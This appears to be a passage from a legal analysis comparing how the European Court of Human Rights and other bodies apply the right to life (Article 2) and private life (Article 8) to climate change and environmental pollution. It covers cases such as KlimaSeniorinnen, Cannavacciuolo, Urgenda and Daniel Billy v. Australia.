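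The Chamber did not say that the Norwegian complaint would have failed under Article 2, or that it resembled the ones the committees had rejected. It could hardly have relied on the same ground, since the committees had dealt only with individuals and the applicants left in the Norwegian case were organisations. *Engels* relies on a paragraph of *KlimaSeniorinnen* that decided nothing about imminence, and *Greenpeace Nordic* mentions *Engels* when explaining why it will look only at Article 8. A later reader could easily take these citations for settled authority against Article 2, although none of these cases argues for that conclusion in any detail.

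### The doubt becomes a reason

In *Fliegenschnee and Others v. Austria* (2025), a man born in 1940, a woman born in 1997, a farmer and the environmental organisation Global 2000 asked an Austrian minister to use her powers under the Trade Act to ban the sale of fossil fuels from set dates. She replied that the Act gave her no such power. When they appealed, the Vienna Regional Administrative Court said that the Article 2 duty to protect people from natural disasters and environmental risks covered only geographically limited risks. The applicants objected that nobody had explained why the duty was limited in this way.

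The Strasbourg Court neither endorsed nor rejected this geographical limit, which would exclude every global danger from Article 2. But it had already accepted in *KlimaSeniorinnen* that Article 2 might apply to climate change, which is difficult to reconcile with such a limit.

The Court made two small changes to what the Grand Chamber had said, both unfavourable to applicants. The first turned a sufficient condition for triggering Article 2 into a necessary one. The Grand Chamber had said that a serious risk of a significant decline in life expectancy ought to be enough to trigger Article 2 for someone who already qualified as a victim. In its summary of the test in *Fliegenschnee* (para 26), the Court said that Article 2 would "only be triggered if" such a risk existed, and cited the Grand Chamber's paragraph without noting the change.

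This could matter for sudden disasters. Suppose a forty-year-old with another forty years to live has a 1% chance of dying soon because a glacier above the village may collapse. That chance reduces their life expectancy by about five months. Many people would call the danger serious, but it is less obviously a "significant decline" in life expectancy. The phrase suits heat and air pollution, which shorten many lives gradually, better than a small chance of a catastrophe.

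The Court's reasoning also changed. It said it was "questionable" whether Austria's alleged shortcomings had life-threatening consequences for these applicants, and that it "therefore" considered it appropriate to examine the complaints under Article 8 alone (para 30). This doubt was its reason for choosing Article 8, whereas in *KlimaSeniorinnen* the Grand Chamber had expressed a doubt and then set it aside because Article 8 was sufficient. The Court came closer here to saying that the threat to life was too weak, but it again did not hold that Article 2 was inapplicable.

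*High Thresholds and Wide Margins* (2026), a commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, concludes that in *Fliegenschnee* the Court demanded no more than it had in previous cases. For Article 2, that conclusion is hard to reconcile with the word "only". The difference did not affect the outcome, because the Court declared the whole application inadmissible under Article 8. The oldest applicant said he had heart disease and had had a heart attack, but sent the Court no evidence of either. The Court did not decide whether Global 2000 had standing, because its complaint was manifestly ill-founded anyway.

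All three judges who decided *Engels* also sat on the *Fliegenschnee* Chamber, and they deliberated on both cases on 1 July 2025. In *Engels*, they held that Article 2 did not apply. In *Fliegenschnee*, which they finished in November, they and four colleagues called its applicability doubtful and left the question undecided. They seem unlikely to have seen a great difference between the two complaints. They probably thought that little depended on how they dealt with Article 2, since the applicants were going to lose under Article 8 as well.

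### Campania: the right to life without a diagnosis

While the Court was avoiding Article 2 in climate cases, it applied the article in *Cannavacciuolo* to pollution across an area with 2.9 million inhabitants. The area, around Naples and Caserta in Campania, is known in Italy as the *Terra dei Fuochi*, or Land of Fires. For decades, criminal groups, companies and private individuals had dumped, buried and burned waste there, much of it hazardous.

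The authorities had known about the practice since at least 1988, according to a parliamentary commission that reported in 1996. The commission also relayed a local health authority's finding that cancer death rates had doubled in 35 municipalities. In 1997 an informer told another commission in detail how waste was being buried, and the state kept his evidence secret until 2013. Between 2000 and 2002, the regional environmental agency found about 980 illegal waste dumps. In 2004 an article in *The Lancet Oncology* reported that cancer mortality was rising in part of the area and called for an immediate investigation of the link with waste. Ministerial directives issued from December 2013 onwards eventually named ninety affected municipalities, which hold about half the region's population.

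Some of the applicants had cancer or had lost a relative to it. The Court's list of applicants records no illness for Mario Cannavacciuolo, who gave the case its name and had lived in the town of Acerra since 1950. Italy did not seriously dispute that dioxins and heavy metals can kill, but it argued that nobody had proved that the pollution had caused any particular applicant's disease.

The Court first observed that this case differed from its earlier ones because the pollution could not be tied to one factory or one substance, and the state had not licensed the activity, which took place "beyond the bounds of any form of legality". It then went through the elements of Article 2 (paras 383–392). It found that dumping and burning hazardous waste without any control is inherently dangerous, and that the authorities had known about it since the early 1990s at the latest. The early health studies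 had raised credible concerns about life-threatening effects, though they had not proved that the waste was causing cancer. The Court also noted that in 2011 the United States Navy, with only limited information from the Italian authorities, had issued precautions to its personnel in parts of the area.

The Court concluded from this that the risk to life was real. It accepted that the risk was also imminent because the applicants had long lived in the listed municipalities, and because the pollution had been "ongoing, omnipresent and unavoidable for decades" and was still continuing when they applied. After these findings, the Court did not consider it "necessary or appropriate" to ask them to prove a link between a particular pollutant and a particular illness or death.

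This departed sharply from *Brincat*, where the Maltese shipyard workers fell outside Article 2 because their conditions were not life-threatening. The Court acknowledged the contrast but did not explain it. The reason may be that the workers' exposure was in the past, while that of the people of Campania was continuing. Even so, the workers could identify the substance they had inhaled and the employer who had exposed them to it, which most of the Italian applicants could not do.

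The Court then took a precautionary approach to scientific uncertainty, citing *Tătar*. It reasoned that uncertainty about how the pollution had affected a particular person did not remove the state's duty to protect, because an important part of that duty is to investigate the risk and assess how serious it is. Otherwise a state could fail to study a danger and then cite the lack of evidence to deny that it had any duty. This reasoning applies beyond waste, since governments often know least about the dangers they have not examined. But the Court confined it to "the specific circumstances of the present case", where the general risk had been known for a long time.

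The Court found that Italy had violated Article 2 and that it was unnecessary to examine Article 8, because the applicants had used essentially the same arguments for both. In *Guerra*, it had found a violation of Article 8 and considered it unnecessary to examine Article 2. ECHR Blog's *A Landmark Judgment* (2025) describes the case against Italy as the first in which the Court found a breach of the right to life over large-scale environmental pollution. Verfassungsblog's *A New Step in the Greening of the Right to Life* (2025) notes that the judges were unanimous.

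The judgment helps anticipatory claims by showing that Article 2 can protect people who cannot prove that they are ill or ever will be. But the risk was imminent because people had already been exposed for decades. A danger that has not yet reached anyone, such as an explosion at a plant with a clean record, would still have to satisfy the test in some other way.

### Two more cases from Campania

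*Cannavacciuolo* does not seem to have made Article 2 the normal article for deadly pollution, even in the same region. In *L.F. and Others v. Italy* (2025), decided three months later, 153 people complained about the Pisano foundry near Salerno (University of Padova Human Rights Centre, *Private Life and Right to Life at Risk*). The Court found a breach of Article 8 but refused to consider the complaint under Article 2. Radina's *Is Article 8 Enough?* (2025) presents this refusal as part of a wider sidelining of the right to life in environmental cases.

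The 2026 judgment in *Addonizio and Others v. Italy* concerned the long-term effects of waste mismanagement in the Land of Fires. *From Proving Harm to Reviewing Risk* (Ismayilova, 2026) discusses it as a case under Article 8, and argues that it matters because it continues a gradual change in how the Court handles environmental evidence, not because it widens the article. This doesn't show that the Court has retreated from *Cannavacciuolo*, since it often uses one article without ruling out the other. But Article 2 has evidently not replaced Article 8 since *Cannavacciuolo*, even for waste in the same part of Italy.

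### Why the Court treated Campania differently

The Court has never explained why it applied Article 2 in the Campania case but declined to decide whether Article 2 applies to climate change. There are several possible explanations, some better than others.

The distinction closest to the Court's own words is the long history of known exposure in Campania. By itself it does not separate the two situations very well, because Switzerland's own environment office had also warned that heatwaves strain the heart and lungs and put older people particularly at risk. People in Switzerland had also already died from heat. A sharper difference is whether people can protect themselves. The Court called the Italian pollution "unavoidable", but thought that the Swiss applicants could largely cope by adapting. One of them spent hot days indoors with the blinds down and the air conditioning on. The Court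 made this point about victim status, but it is just as relevant to how serious a threat to someone's life is.

The official list of municipalities probably mattered a great deal. It allowed the Court to decide who was at risk by looking at addresses, without weighing medical evidence for each person. The Court declared some complaints inadmissible because the applicants had not shown that they or their relatives lived in the affected areas. The list was a rough measure of danger. The applicants cited a 2018 Senate committee report which said that the authorities had based the list on presumptions, and that places left off it were not necessarily clean. But Italy was badly placed to object to the list because it was the state's own. Climate change has no such boundary. The Court remarked in *KlimaSeniorinnen* that climate change affects everyone to some degree, and this made the Court anxious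 to limit who could complain.

The Court usually cites judicial economy as its reason for deciding a case under only one article. That explains why it stops at one article when two would lead to the same result, but not why it chose Article 2 in *Cannavacciuolo* and Article 8 in *KlimaSeniorinnen*. Judge Georgios Serghides, who partly dissented in *Cannavacciuolo*, objected to leaving the second article unexamined. He agreed that Italy had breached Article 2, but thought that the Court should also have examined Article 8, and he rejected the distinction between "main" and "secondary" complaints that lies behind such omissions.

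A post on Strasbourg Observers, a blog about the Court's case law, reads *Cannavacciuolo* partly as evidence of "politicisation and exceptionalism" about climate change since *KlimaSeniorinnen*. The *KlimaSeniorinnen* judgment gives this reading some support. The Court worried that generous access to the courts would upset the separation of powers by giving people a way to force changes in general climate policy, but it was discussing victim status, not Article 2.

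In separate opinions in *Cannavacciuolo*, Judge Frédéric Krenc called it artificial to draw a sharp line between climate and environment, and Judge Serghides argued that waste resembles climate change because it crosses borders, harms future generations and requires changes throughout the economy. They were criticising the Court's refusal to let associations sue over pollution as they can over climate change, and neither accused it of keeping climate cases out of Article 2. But their comparison suggests that the physical differences between the two dangers cannot fully justify treating them differently.

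The main weakness of the political explanation is that the Court also put Article 2 aside in *L.F.*, which concerned a foundry and had nothing to do with climate policy. It had done the same in cases about gold mines and gas terminals long before it heard a climate case. Choosing Article 8 also didn't protect Switzerland, which lost. Caution about climate policy may have made the Grand Chamber more reluctant to rule on Article 2, but the Court usually chooses Article 8 anyway, and *Cannavacciuolo* is the exception.

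Disagreement among judges does not explain the departure either. Raffaele Sabato sat in both *KlimaSeniorinnen* and *Cannavacciuolo*. In May 2025, a little over three months after the *Cannavacciuolo* judgment was published, he and Krenc were two of the three judges who rejected the Italian climate complaints. They evidently thought that the cases differed on their facts.

One of those facts is which applicants remained in each case. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* and *Greenpeace Nordic*, the Court rejected the individuals' complaints and only associations remained. In *Cannavacciuolo*, it rejected the associations' complaints and kept those of individuals who lived in the polluted towns, so it could apply Article 2 to particular people's lives. Together with the official list and the unavoidable exposure, this explains the result better than anything about climate change itself. It does not explain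 *L.F.*, where the Court decided the case under Article 8 alone even though the applicants were individuals living near an identified source of pollution.

The Court may have to say more about Article 2 in *Müllner v. Austria*, brought by an individual who alleges concrete harm from climate change. Verfassungsblog's *Key Implications of the Next ECHR Climate Case, Müllner v. Austria* (June 2026) described the case as possibly the next major test of the Swiss judgment. If the Court accepts the applicant as a victim, this will be its first case involving the kind of person for whom the Grand Chamber devised its shortcut to Article 2. The Court could still find it unnecessary to go beyond Article 8.

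## Do other courts and human rights bodies separate the two rights in the same way?

The Dutch Supreme Court, Austria's Constitutional Court and an English judge have all treated Articles 2 and 8 together when applying the Convention, so the Strasbourg Court's practice of deciding a case under Article 8 and leaving Article 2 open does not seem to follow from the Convention itself. The UN Human Rights Committee, which applies a different treaty, separated the right to life from the right to private life in a climate case but ruled on both.

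### The Netherlands

Urgenda, a Dutch sustainability foundation, asked the courts to make the state cut greenhouse gas emissions faster. The government had aimed to cut emissions by 30% from 1990 levels by 2020, but after 2011 it settled for an EU-wide target of 20%. In 2015 a district court ordered a cut of at least 25%. It relied on the duty of care in Dutch law because it thought Urgenda was not a victim and could not invoke the Convention directly. The Court of Appeal upheld the order in 2018, but under Articles 2 and 8, and the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) agreed.

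Dutch judges have to interpret the Convention as the Strasbourg Court does, or at least by the same standards. In 2019 that court had not yet decided a climate case. The Dutch judges could have asked it for an advisory opinion, but they considered the answer clear enough.

The judges took the phrase "real and immediate risk" from the Strasbourg case law on Article 2. They said that "immediate" means the risk must directly threaten the people involved, not that the harm must come soon. On this reading, if a rising sea may flood a village in 2050, its residents already face an immediate risk. The judges said that the risk need not be short-term under Article 8 either.

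The state argued that climate change was not specific enough for either article to apply, because its causes and effects were global. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands replied that Articles 2 and 8 still offered protection, even if the danger was a few decades away and threatened large parts of the population rather than particular people. It referred to the precautionary principle and said a "sufficiently genuine possibility" of the danger materialising was enough to require suitable measures. It also accepted the Court of Appeal's finding that people already alive, especially the young, would probably face the effects in their lifetime.

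Five years later, in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Grand Chamber did not go quite so far, because it still required the risk to be somewhat close in time. A Dutch court would now have to take that requirement into account.

The Supreme Court referred to the two articles collectively because the duties under them overlap. The overlap does not by itself justify this, because two articles can require the same measures but apply in different circumstances. But the court had already set out when each article applies, and it found that climate change was a "real and immediate risk" in the Article 2 sense. The Grand Chamber concluded from the same overlap that it could examine Article 8 alone. The overlap therefore makes the choice of article less important, but it gives no reason to prefer Article 8.

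The Dutch judges also addressed whose life must be at risk when only an organisation is complaining, a question the Grand Chamber avoided. They said that Articles 2 and 8 protect the population as a whole as well as specific people, and that Urgenda was acting for everyone living in the Netherlands. Dutch law made this easier because it lets organisations bring claims on behalf of people with similar interests. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands accepted that Urgenda could not have complained to Strasbourg.

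This was much easier because the state did not dispute that climate change was dangerous, that it threatened the lives of people in the Netherlands, or that emissions urgently had to fall. It disputed only whether the Convention obliged it to cut emissions, and by how much. The judges therefore did not have to decide how strong the evidence must be when a government denies that the danger is real.

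### The Torres Strait

The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of eighteen experts, hears complaints under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Its conclusions do not bind states as a court's judgment would. Article 6 of the Covenant protects the right to life, Article 17 protects privacy, family and home, and Article 27 protects the culture of minorities.

In 2019 eight Indigenous people from four low-lying islands between Australia and New Guinea complained, for themselves and six of their children, that Australia was doing too little about climate change. Every year the sea floods the village on Boigu, and Masig loses about a metre of land. Salt water had ruined gardens, and a tidal surge had destroyed family graves. They said that without urgent action, two of the islands would become uninhabitable in ten years and the other two in ten to fifteen.

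In the UN Human Rights Committee's *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2022), usually called *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, the majority read the right to life in Article 6 broadly. It said that the right covers reasonably foreseeable threats and includes a right to live with dignity, and that a state can violate it even if nobody dies. But the majority found no violation of Article 6. The islanders who brought the claim had not shown that their health had suffered, or that they faced a real and reasonably foreseeable risk of physical danger or "extreme precarity". The majority also thought their Article 6 claim was mainly about preserving their culture, which Article 27 covers. Even if the islands would become uninhabitable in ten to fifteen years, the majority considered that Australia had time to protect the islanders or, if necessary, relocate them. Australia was already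 building sea walls, and the Committee could not conclude that these would be insufficient.

The same Committee found that Australia had violated Article 17. The islanders had asked for better sea walls for decades, and Australia had not explained why it took so long to build them. It also had not contested their account of how flooding, erosion and the loss of crops and fish had harmed their homes and family life. The majority found a violation of Article 27 for similar reasons.

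Carlos Gómez Martínez, who dissented because he would have found no violation at all, asked how the Committee could find Australia's measures insufficient under Articles 17 and 27 when it could not call them insufficient under Article 6. The majority did not answer him directly, but its reasoning suggests that it was looking at past harm under Article 17 and future danger under Article 6. Australia lost under Article 17 because it had not built seawalls in time, and won under Article 6 partly because it was now building them.

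This limits how much the decision helps anticipatory claims. The right to life claim failed, and the private life claim succeeded because the sea had already damaged people's homes and gardens. The Committee said that states must prevent serious and foreseeable interference with the home, which could include interference that has not yet begun, but it did not have to apply that principle to someone whose home was still intact.

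Five of the eighteen members would also have found a violation of the right to life. Arif Bulkan, Marcia Kran and Vasilka Sancin argued that the majority was wrong to borrow the "real and foreseeable risk" test from *Teitiota v. New Zealand*, in which a man sought refugee status because of climate change. They preferred the "reasonably foreseeable threat" test, which the Committee had used in a case about pesticides in Paraguay. It is unclear how much lower this test is, but they thought the islanders met even the majority's test because they had lost food, livelihoods and shelter. They also objected that by concentrating on the future, the majority had overlooked the harm already done to the islanders' ability to live with dignity, which promises of future sea walls could not make up for.

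Hernán Quezada Cabrera took a similar view in a separate opinion. Duncan Laki Muhumuza relied on the Dutch Court of Appeal's description of climate change as "a real and imminent threat". Muhumuza also wrote that Australia had taken no measures to reduce emissions, which is hard to reconcile with Australia's report that its emissions had fallen by 20% since 2005.

I think the dissenters' best argument is the one about present harm, but it would not help someone a danger has not yet affected. The dissenters' objection to relying on promised measures matters more for that person. The majority accepted walls due for completion by 2023 as a reason to think the islanders were safe, although work on three of the four islands was not scheduled to start until 2021 or 2022.

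The Committee accepted the islanders' right-to-life complaint under Article 6 for examination and rejected it on the evidence, explaining what they had failed to prove. The Strasbourg Court in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, by contrast, left the right to life undecided.

### Austria and England

The Austrian case that later reached Strasbourg as *Fliegenschnee* contains the most restrictive reading of Article 2, but the court gave very little reasoning for it. The Vienna administrative court (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022) mainly considered whether an EU regulation on national emission targets gave individuals a right to demand a ban on fossil fuels, and held that it did not. The applicants had also relied on the right to life in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and the court made its remark about local dangers in passing while rejecting that argument. It treated the limit as evident, spent part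 of one sentence on it and cited nothing in support. It did not discuss Article 8.

The limit is also hard to apply. One of the original applicants was a municipality in Styria that feared mudslides after heavy rain. A mudslide is a local danger, and the Strasbourg Court had applied Article 2 to one in *Budayeva*. The Vienna court would presumably have said that the cause was global, but a global cause does not make a mudslide less dangerous to the people in its path. The applicants made much the same point when they appealed, arguing that a threat to life does not become smaller because it extends beyond one place.

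Austria's Constitutional Court, the Verfassungsgerichtshof (2023), dismissed the appeal without adopting the limit. It discussed Article 2, Article 8 and the Convention's protection of property together, and said that serious environmental harm can give rise to duties under all three. It also said that no direct danger to health was necessary, citing only Article 8 judgments although the passage covers all three rights. It dismissed the appeal because fundamental rights do not normally entitle anyone to a particular measure, and the choice between measures belongs to the legislature. The applicants had asked for one particular regulation, so they would have lost whichever article the court had used.

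In an English case about a landfill site, a judge combined the two articles to deal with a local danger. Mathew Richards, a young boy with a lung condition, lived near Walleys Quarry in Staffordshire, which gave off hydrogen sulphide. He argued that the Environment Agency, the regulator, was not protecting him. Monckton Chambers, where his barristers worked, describes the High Court's 2021 judgment as a ruling on "combined" duties under Articles 2 and 8. According to the law firm Weightmans' *Air pollution, human rights and health*, the judge found that continued exposure was "an inevitable precursor" to a chronic lung disease that would shorten the boy's life, and that the risk was therefore real and immediate. The Maltese shipyard workers in *Brincat* had failed on that point.

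UK Human Rights Blog's *Court of Appeal examines limits of judicial authority* (2022) reports that the Court of Appeal set aside the judge's declaration of what the agency had to do in 2022. According to Francis Taylor Building, another barristers' chambers, the appeal judges held that it was not for a court to prescribe precise outcomes and timescales. As in Austria, the difficulty was how much a court may order. The case offers little guidance on uncertain dangers, because doctors could examine the boy and inspectors could measure the gas.

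### Dangers that are global and uncertain

The Dutch reasoning is the most useful of these for a danger that nobody can date or confine to one place. If "immediate" means that a risk directly threatens people, it can cover a catastrophe that might happen next year or in thirty years. But the precautionary part of the reasoning is weaker than it looks, because scientists and the Dutch government agreed that emissions cause warming and that warming kills people. The uncertainty was about how bad the effects would be, and when they would occur. A court would find it much harder to decide whether there was a "sufficiently genuine possibility" of harm if experts disagreed about whether the harm could happen at all.

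The global nature of the danger is less of an obstacle. In *Urgenda*, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands held that each state must do "its part", however small its share of world emissions. It reasoned that otherwise every state could excuse itself by pointing to the others, and that every tonne avoided leaves more of the carbon budget, the amount the world can still emit. One country's action can also reduce the risk of accidents. Suppose twenty countries each have one laboratory working on dangerous viruses, and each laboratory has a one in 1,000 chance per year of starting a pandemic. A country that makes its own laboratory safe removes about a twentieth of the danger. The argument fails if the work moves abroad, though the Court of Appeal in *Urgenda* rejected a similar objection about emissions because the state had not shown that this would happen. The argument also does not support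 a claim against a country that has no such laboratory, except perhaps a claim about how well it prepares for an outbreak.

The Human Rights Committee's reasoning about time would favour governments, because if ten years is long enough for a state to take further measures, a danger thirty years away is even less likely to violate the right to life. That makes some sense for sea walls, which a state can still build later, but much less for greenhouse gases, which accumulate. The Dutch judges treated delay as making the problem worse. Whether the Committee's argument applies to another danger should therefore depend on whether a state could still prevent that danger once it is close.

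The Dutch judges also had an agreed figure to apply. A scenario published by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 2007 had rich countries cutting emissions by 25–40% by 2020, and states had endorsed that range at successive climate conferences. The judges ordered a cut of 25%, the lowest in the range, and said that courts could impose such a duty only in "clear-cut cases". Most other global dangers have no such agreed figure. Without one, a court could still act against a state that did nothing at all, as the Supreme Court of the Netherlands said explicitly. The Verfassungsgerichtshof likewise said that a legislature exceeds its discretion if protective measures are completely absent or obviously unsuitable. Neither court made this minimum duty depend on whether the claim came under Article 2 or Article 8.

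## Is the threshold of Article 8 really lower?

The usual reason for preferring Article 8 is that applicants seem to have to show less before the Court reaches the merits. This is mostly true for someone who lives next to a dangerous installation. But since *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Court has applied a separate and much stricter test to individuals' complaints about climate change under both articles, so the threshold of Article 8 is hardly lower for them. Associations can avoid that test, but so far only in climate cases.

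### The two articles side by side

The table compares what the Court has required of people the danger has not yet injured. A local hazard here means one at an identifiable place, such as a mine or a gas terminal.

| | Article 2 | Article 8, local hazard | Article 8, climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity of the feared harm | A threat to life | Harm to health, well-being or quality of life, well above the ordinary hazards of city life | Serious harm to life, health, well-being or quality of life; for individuals, in practice, perhaps a critical medical condition |
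| Certainty | A serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat | Possible exposure can be enough, especially if official documents describe the danger | The Court accepts the general science, but individuals must prove their own exposure and vulnerability |
| Closeness in time | Imminent; in climate cases, at least "an element" of proximity | No fixed requirement; decades may be acceptable | No fixed requirement, but remoteness counts against an individual |
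| Causal link | Reasonable measures could have had a real prospect of reducing the harm | The same | The same, although the link is weaker |
| Personal connection | The applicant's own life; in Campania, living in a listed town was enough | A close link with the applicant's home or private life, usually because they live nearby | Individuals: intense exposure and a pressing need for protection. Associations: no member has to qualify as a victim |

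Article 8's clearest advantage over Article 2 is that the feared harm can be less severe. Since *López Ostra*, applicants have not had to show a serious danger to their health. Someone kept awake every night by a nearby factory may have a claim under Article 8 but has none under Article 2. The European Court of Human Rights repeated in *KlimaSeniorinnen* that it is often impossible to measure pollution's effects on one person, or to separate them from the effects of age, work and lifestyle.

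Article 8 also requires less certainty than Article 2, as *Hardy and Maile* shows, but the difference has narrowed since the Court accepted inconclusive health studies under Article 2 in the Campania case.

The Court took Article 8 further in *Case of Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* (2025). It held that Article 8 still applied even though the oil companies had given up all ten of the disputed exploration licences before the ruling. People have a right to information about the environmental effects of a planned activity so that they can avoid harm, and that right cannot depend on whether the harm later occurs. This helps anyone who complains that a government never assessed a danger, because the government cannot reply that the danger came to nothing. Article 2 may offer the same advantage, however, since it also includes a duty to inform people about threats to their lives.

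The Court has never made imminence a condition of Article 8, and in *Taşkın* it accepted a risk that might last for decades. But the timing of a risk still matters, because the Court applies a strict rule under both articles on who counts as a victim of a future violation. This rule has mattered less than one might expect in cases about local hazards, because the Court has often merged victim status with applicability. In those cases, residents who showed a close link between the hazard and their homes did not have to establish victim status separately.

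The rule on causation is the same under both articles. An applicant has to show only that reasonable measures could have had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm, not that they would have prevented it. If proper inspections would have halved the chance of an explosion, the government cannot defend itself by arguing that the plant might have exploded anyway.

*Greenpeace Nordic* shows how long a chain of causes the Court will accept. An exploration licence may lead to extraction, burning the extracted oil produces emissions, and the emissions warm the climate, which harms people. The Court acknowledged that exploration does not always lead to extraction and that companies need further permits before they can extract. It still found a sufficiently close link between the licensing and the harm, because in Norway nobody can extract oil without exploring for it first.

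That left the question of which people could complain about the harm, and on this point climate cases differ most from the rest.

### A separate test for climate change

In a case about a local hazard, whether an applicant can rely on Article 8 depends largely on where they live. The Court considers how severe the harm is, how long it lasts and how closely it affects the applicant, and often how far they live from the hazard. These criteria exclude few applicants when the hazard is climate change, because everyone is exposed to it.

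*KlimaSeniorinnen* set two conditions for individual applicants (paras 487–488). First, the applicant must face a high intensity of exposure to the adverse effects of climate change, meaning that the consequences of government action or inaction for that person, or the risk of them, are significant in level and severity. Second, there must be a pressing need to protect that person individually, because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are missing or inadequate.

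The Court called this threshold "especially high". When applying it, the Court considers local conditions, the applicant's particular vulnerability, whether the risk is localised or general, and the probability, timing, size and duration of the effects. Probability and timing therefore count for much more here than in Article 8 cases about mines and gas terminals, where the Court treats them fairly loosely.

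These are conditions for victim status, but under paragraph 520, whether climate change interferes with someone's private life, or exposes them to a serious enough risk, also "essentially depends" on similar criteria. An individual who fails the victim test therefore cannot argue that Article 8 still applies because climate change has made their life worse.

An individual must pass the same test to bring a claim under Article 2, and so gains little by choosing one article over the other. Article 8 is easier only for someone who has already passed that test. For example, a farm worker with severe heart disease who meets both of the test's conditions has brought the complaint within Article 8, but would also need to show a sufficiently close threat to life for Article 2 to apply.

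The Court limited the test to complaints about a general failure to prevent harm. It said it was not deciding who counts as a victim when a person has already suffered a specific loss, and cited the flood in *Kolyadenko*. Someone who has lost a house to a flood may therefore face an easier test than a neighbour who fears the next one, at least if both blame the state's climate policy.

### Why the Swiss association succeeded and its members did not

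Three of the four Swiss women had more evidence than most people could produce. Ruth Schaub had a pacemaker and a doctor's certificate saying that she had collapsed in his waiting room on a hot day in August 2015. She also said she had been hospitalised after collapsing in a heatwave. Marie-Eve Volkoff Peschon had cardiovascular disease and adjusted her medication when it was hot. Bruna Molinari had asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and her doctor considered it highly probable that her worsening health was connected with heatwaves caused by climate change. The fourth woman, Marie Budry, also had asthma but had never consulted a doctor about the heat.

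The Court agreed that older women were particularly susceptible to heat, but said that this was not enough and that each woman had to show how severely climate change affected her. Because the Court asked whether adaptation could relieve their conditions, the changes the women had made to cope with the heat partly counted against them. Schaub had told the Court that after her stay in hospital she began going to the shops earlier and getting fresh air at night.

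This reasoning removes much of Article 8's appeal. A serious enough effect on quality of life can suffice in a case about a noisy or smelly factory, but here the Court looked for something much closer to a medical emergency.

The association did not have to prove that it or any of its members was a victim. To have standing in a climate case, an association must be lawfully established in the country or have standing to act there (para 502). Its statutes must give it the dedicated purpose of defending the human rights of its members or of other affected people in the country. It must also be genuinely qualified and representative to act for people who face specific threats from climate change to their lives, health or well-being. The Court also considers whether the association is non-profit, what it does, how it governs itself, and whether granting standing would serve the proper administration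 of justice.

The Swiss association met these conditions easily. Nearly 650 of its members were 75 or older, and its statutes committed it to climate protection on their behalf. The Court also took into account that no Swiss court had properly heard the individual women. It justified the special rule by the cost and complexity of climate litigation and by the need to share burdens fairly between generations. The people who will suffer most in the future have little influence on today's decisions, and an association may be one of the few ways to represent their interests. An association that also works for future generations can bring a case on behalf of people alive now, but the Court does not accept future generations themselves as victims.

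### Six Norwegians, three Austrians and the need for proof

The six individuals in *Greenpeace Nordic* were current or former members of Young Friends of the Earth, one of the two applicant organisations. Three identified as Sámi, the indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, and described threats to reindeer herding and fishing. The Court recognised that climate change threatened the traditional Sámi way of life, but could not conclude that the three applicants' own hardships were of "high intensity". All six had lived in Oslo since at least 2021, which probably made it harder to show a direct effect on their own lives.

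Five of the six applicants said climate change had harmed their mental health or affected their life choices. One described episodes of depression and climate anxiety, and said she had sometimes missed school. Another said her worries affected whether she would have children. The Court did not dismiss the seriousness of such conditions. But none of the applicants had sent a medical certificate confirming a diagnosis and explaining how severe the condition was, so the Court said it could not establish a connection between their psychological condition and their complaint (para 304).

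Certificates might not have been enough. The Court also said that the applicants had shown no serious effect beyond what any young person in Norway with some awareness of climate change might experience, and no critical condition that reasonable adaptation could not relieve. A young woman diagnosed with severe anxiety would still have to show that she was unusually badly affected and that she urgently needed protection. The government might answer that she could get treatment.

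The Court accepted both organisations as representatives of affected people. Young Friends of the Earth had 5,224 full members aged 13 to 25. Greenpeace Nordic had 17,493 supporters and donors in Norway at the end of 2023, but no members. An organisation without members can therefore have standing even when six individuals who describe the same danger do not.

*Peter Fliegenschnee and Others against Austria* (2025) shows that an organisation also needs to document its case. The Court accepted Austria's official recognition of Global 2000 as an environmental organisation as proof that it was lawfully established and had an environmental purpose. But Global 2000 had supplied neither its statutes nor detailed information about its members, so the Court found it unclear whether the organisation was dedicated to human rights or representative of affected people. This is slightly hard to reconcile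 with *Greenpeace Nordic*, published about six weeks earlier, in which the Court treated Greenpeace's stated purpose of exposing environmental problems and promoting a "green and peaceful future" as a commitment to defending human rights.

The three Austrian individuals failed mainly for lack of detail and proof. The oldest had not documented his heart disease. The farmer, who complained about drought, had not described any particular vulnerability. The argument that matters most for anticipatory claims came from the youngest, aged 28, who said she was at greater risk because she would live with a warming climate for so long. The Court replied that even members of an especially susceptible group, such as older people, must show a particular severity of harm. Many years of future exposure are evidently not enough without serious effects on the applicant.

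ECHR Blog (2025) concludes from the Norwegian and Austrian cases that individuals must supply medical evidence of how severely climate change affects them. That is right for anyone whose claim relies on illness. But the Court's summary, *Inadmissibility decision concerning Austria* (2025), also mentions the lack of evidence about crop shortfalls, which suggests that a farmer might be able to rely on other evidence, such as harvest records. Economic loss alone might still not meet such a high threshold.

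### Campania: open to residents, closed to associations

In *Case of Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), long residence in one of the officially listed towns was enough to bring applicants within Article 2, supposedly the harder article. Mario Cannavacciuolo had documents showing that doctors had found dioxin in his body in 2007, but the Court did not rely on them when it decided that Article 2 applied. Proving long residence under Article 2 was much easier than proving exceptional vulnerability under Article 8, so it is misleading to rank the two articles by difficulty without considering the danger involved.

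The rule about addresses was strict. Some applicants lived in unlisted towns surrounded by listed ones. They argued that smoke and contaminated water cross municipal boundaries. The Court acknowledged the argument but said it lacked sufficient evidence that the pollution had reached them.

Five associations had also complained, and the Court rejected their complaints. It said that an association relying only on its members' rights is not itself a victim. The associations could not act as representatives either, because nothing prevented their members from applying in their own names, as other residents had done. The Court added that the rule in *KlimaSeniorinnen* rested on considerations specific to climate change, and that this case was "plainly not concerned" with climate change.

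Judge Krenc voted with the majority but expressed his "bewilderment" in a separate opinion. He argued that an association can pool money and expertise, and that it makes little sense to require hundreds of thousands of people to apply individually. He thought the Court should hesitate to exclude an association that national courts have allowed to represent its members. He also pointed out that the Court itself had not examined each resident's exposure separately. Judge Serghides dissented on this point. He called the distinction between climate change and pollution "very technical and not substantive", and said that *KlimaSeniorinnen* had not ruled out special considerations in other kinds of case.

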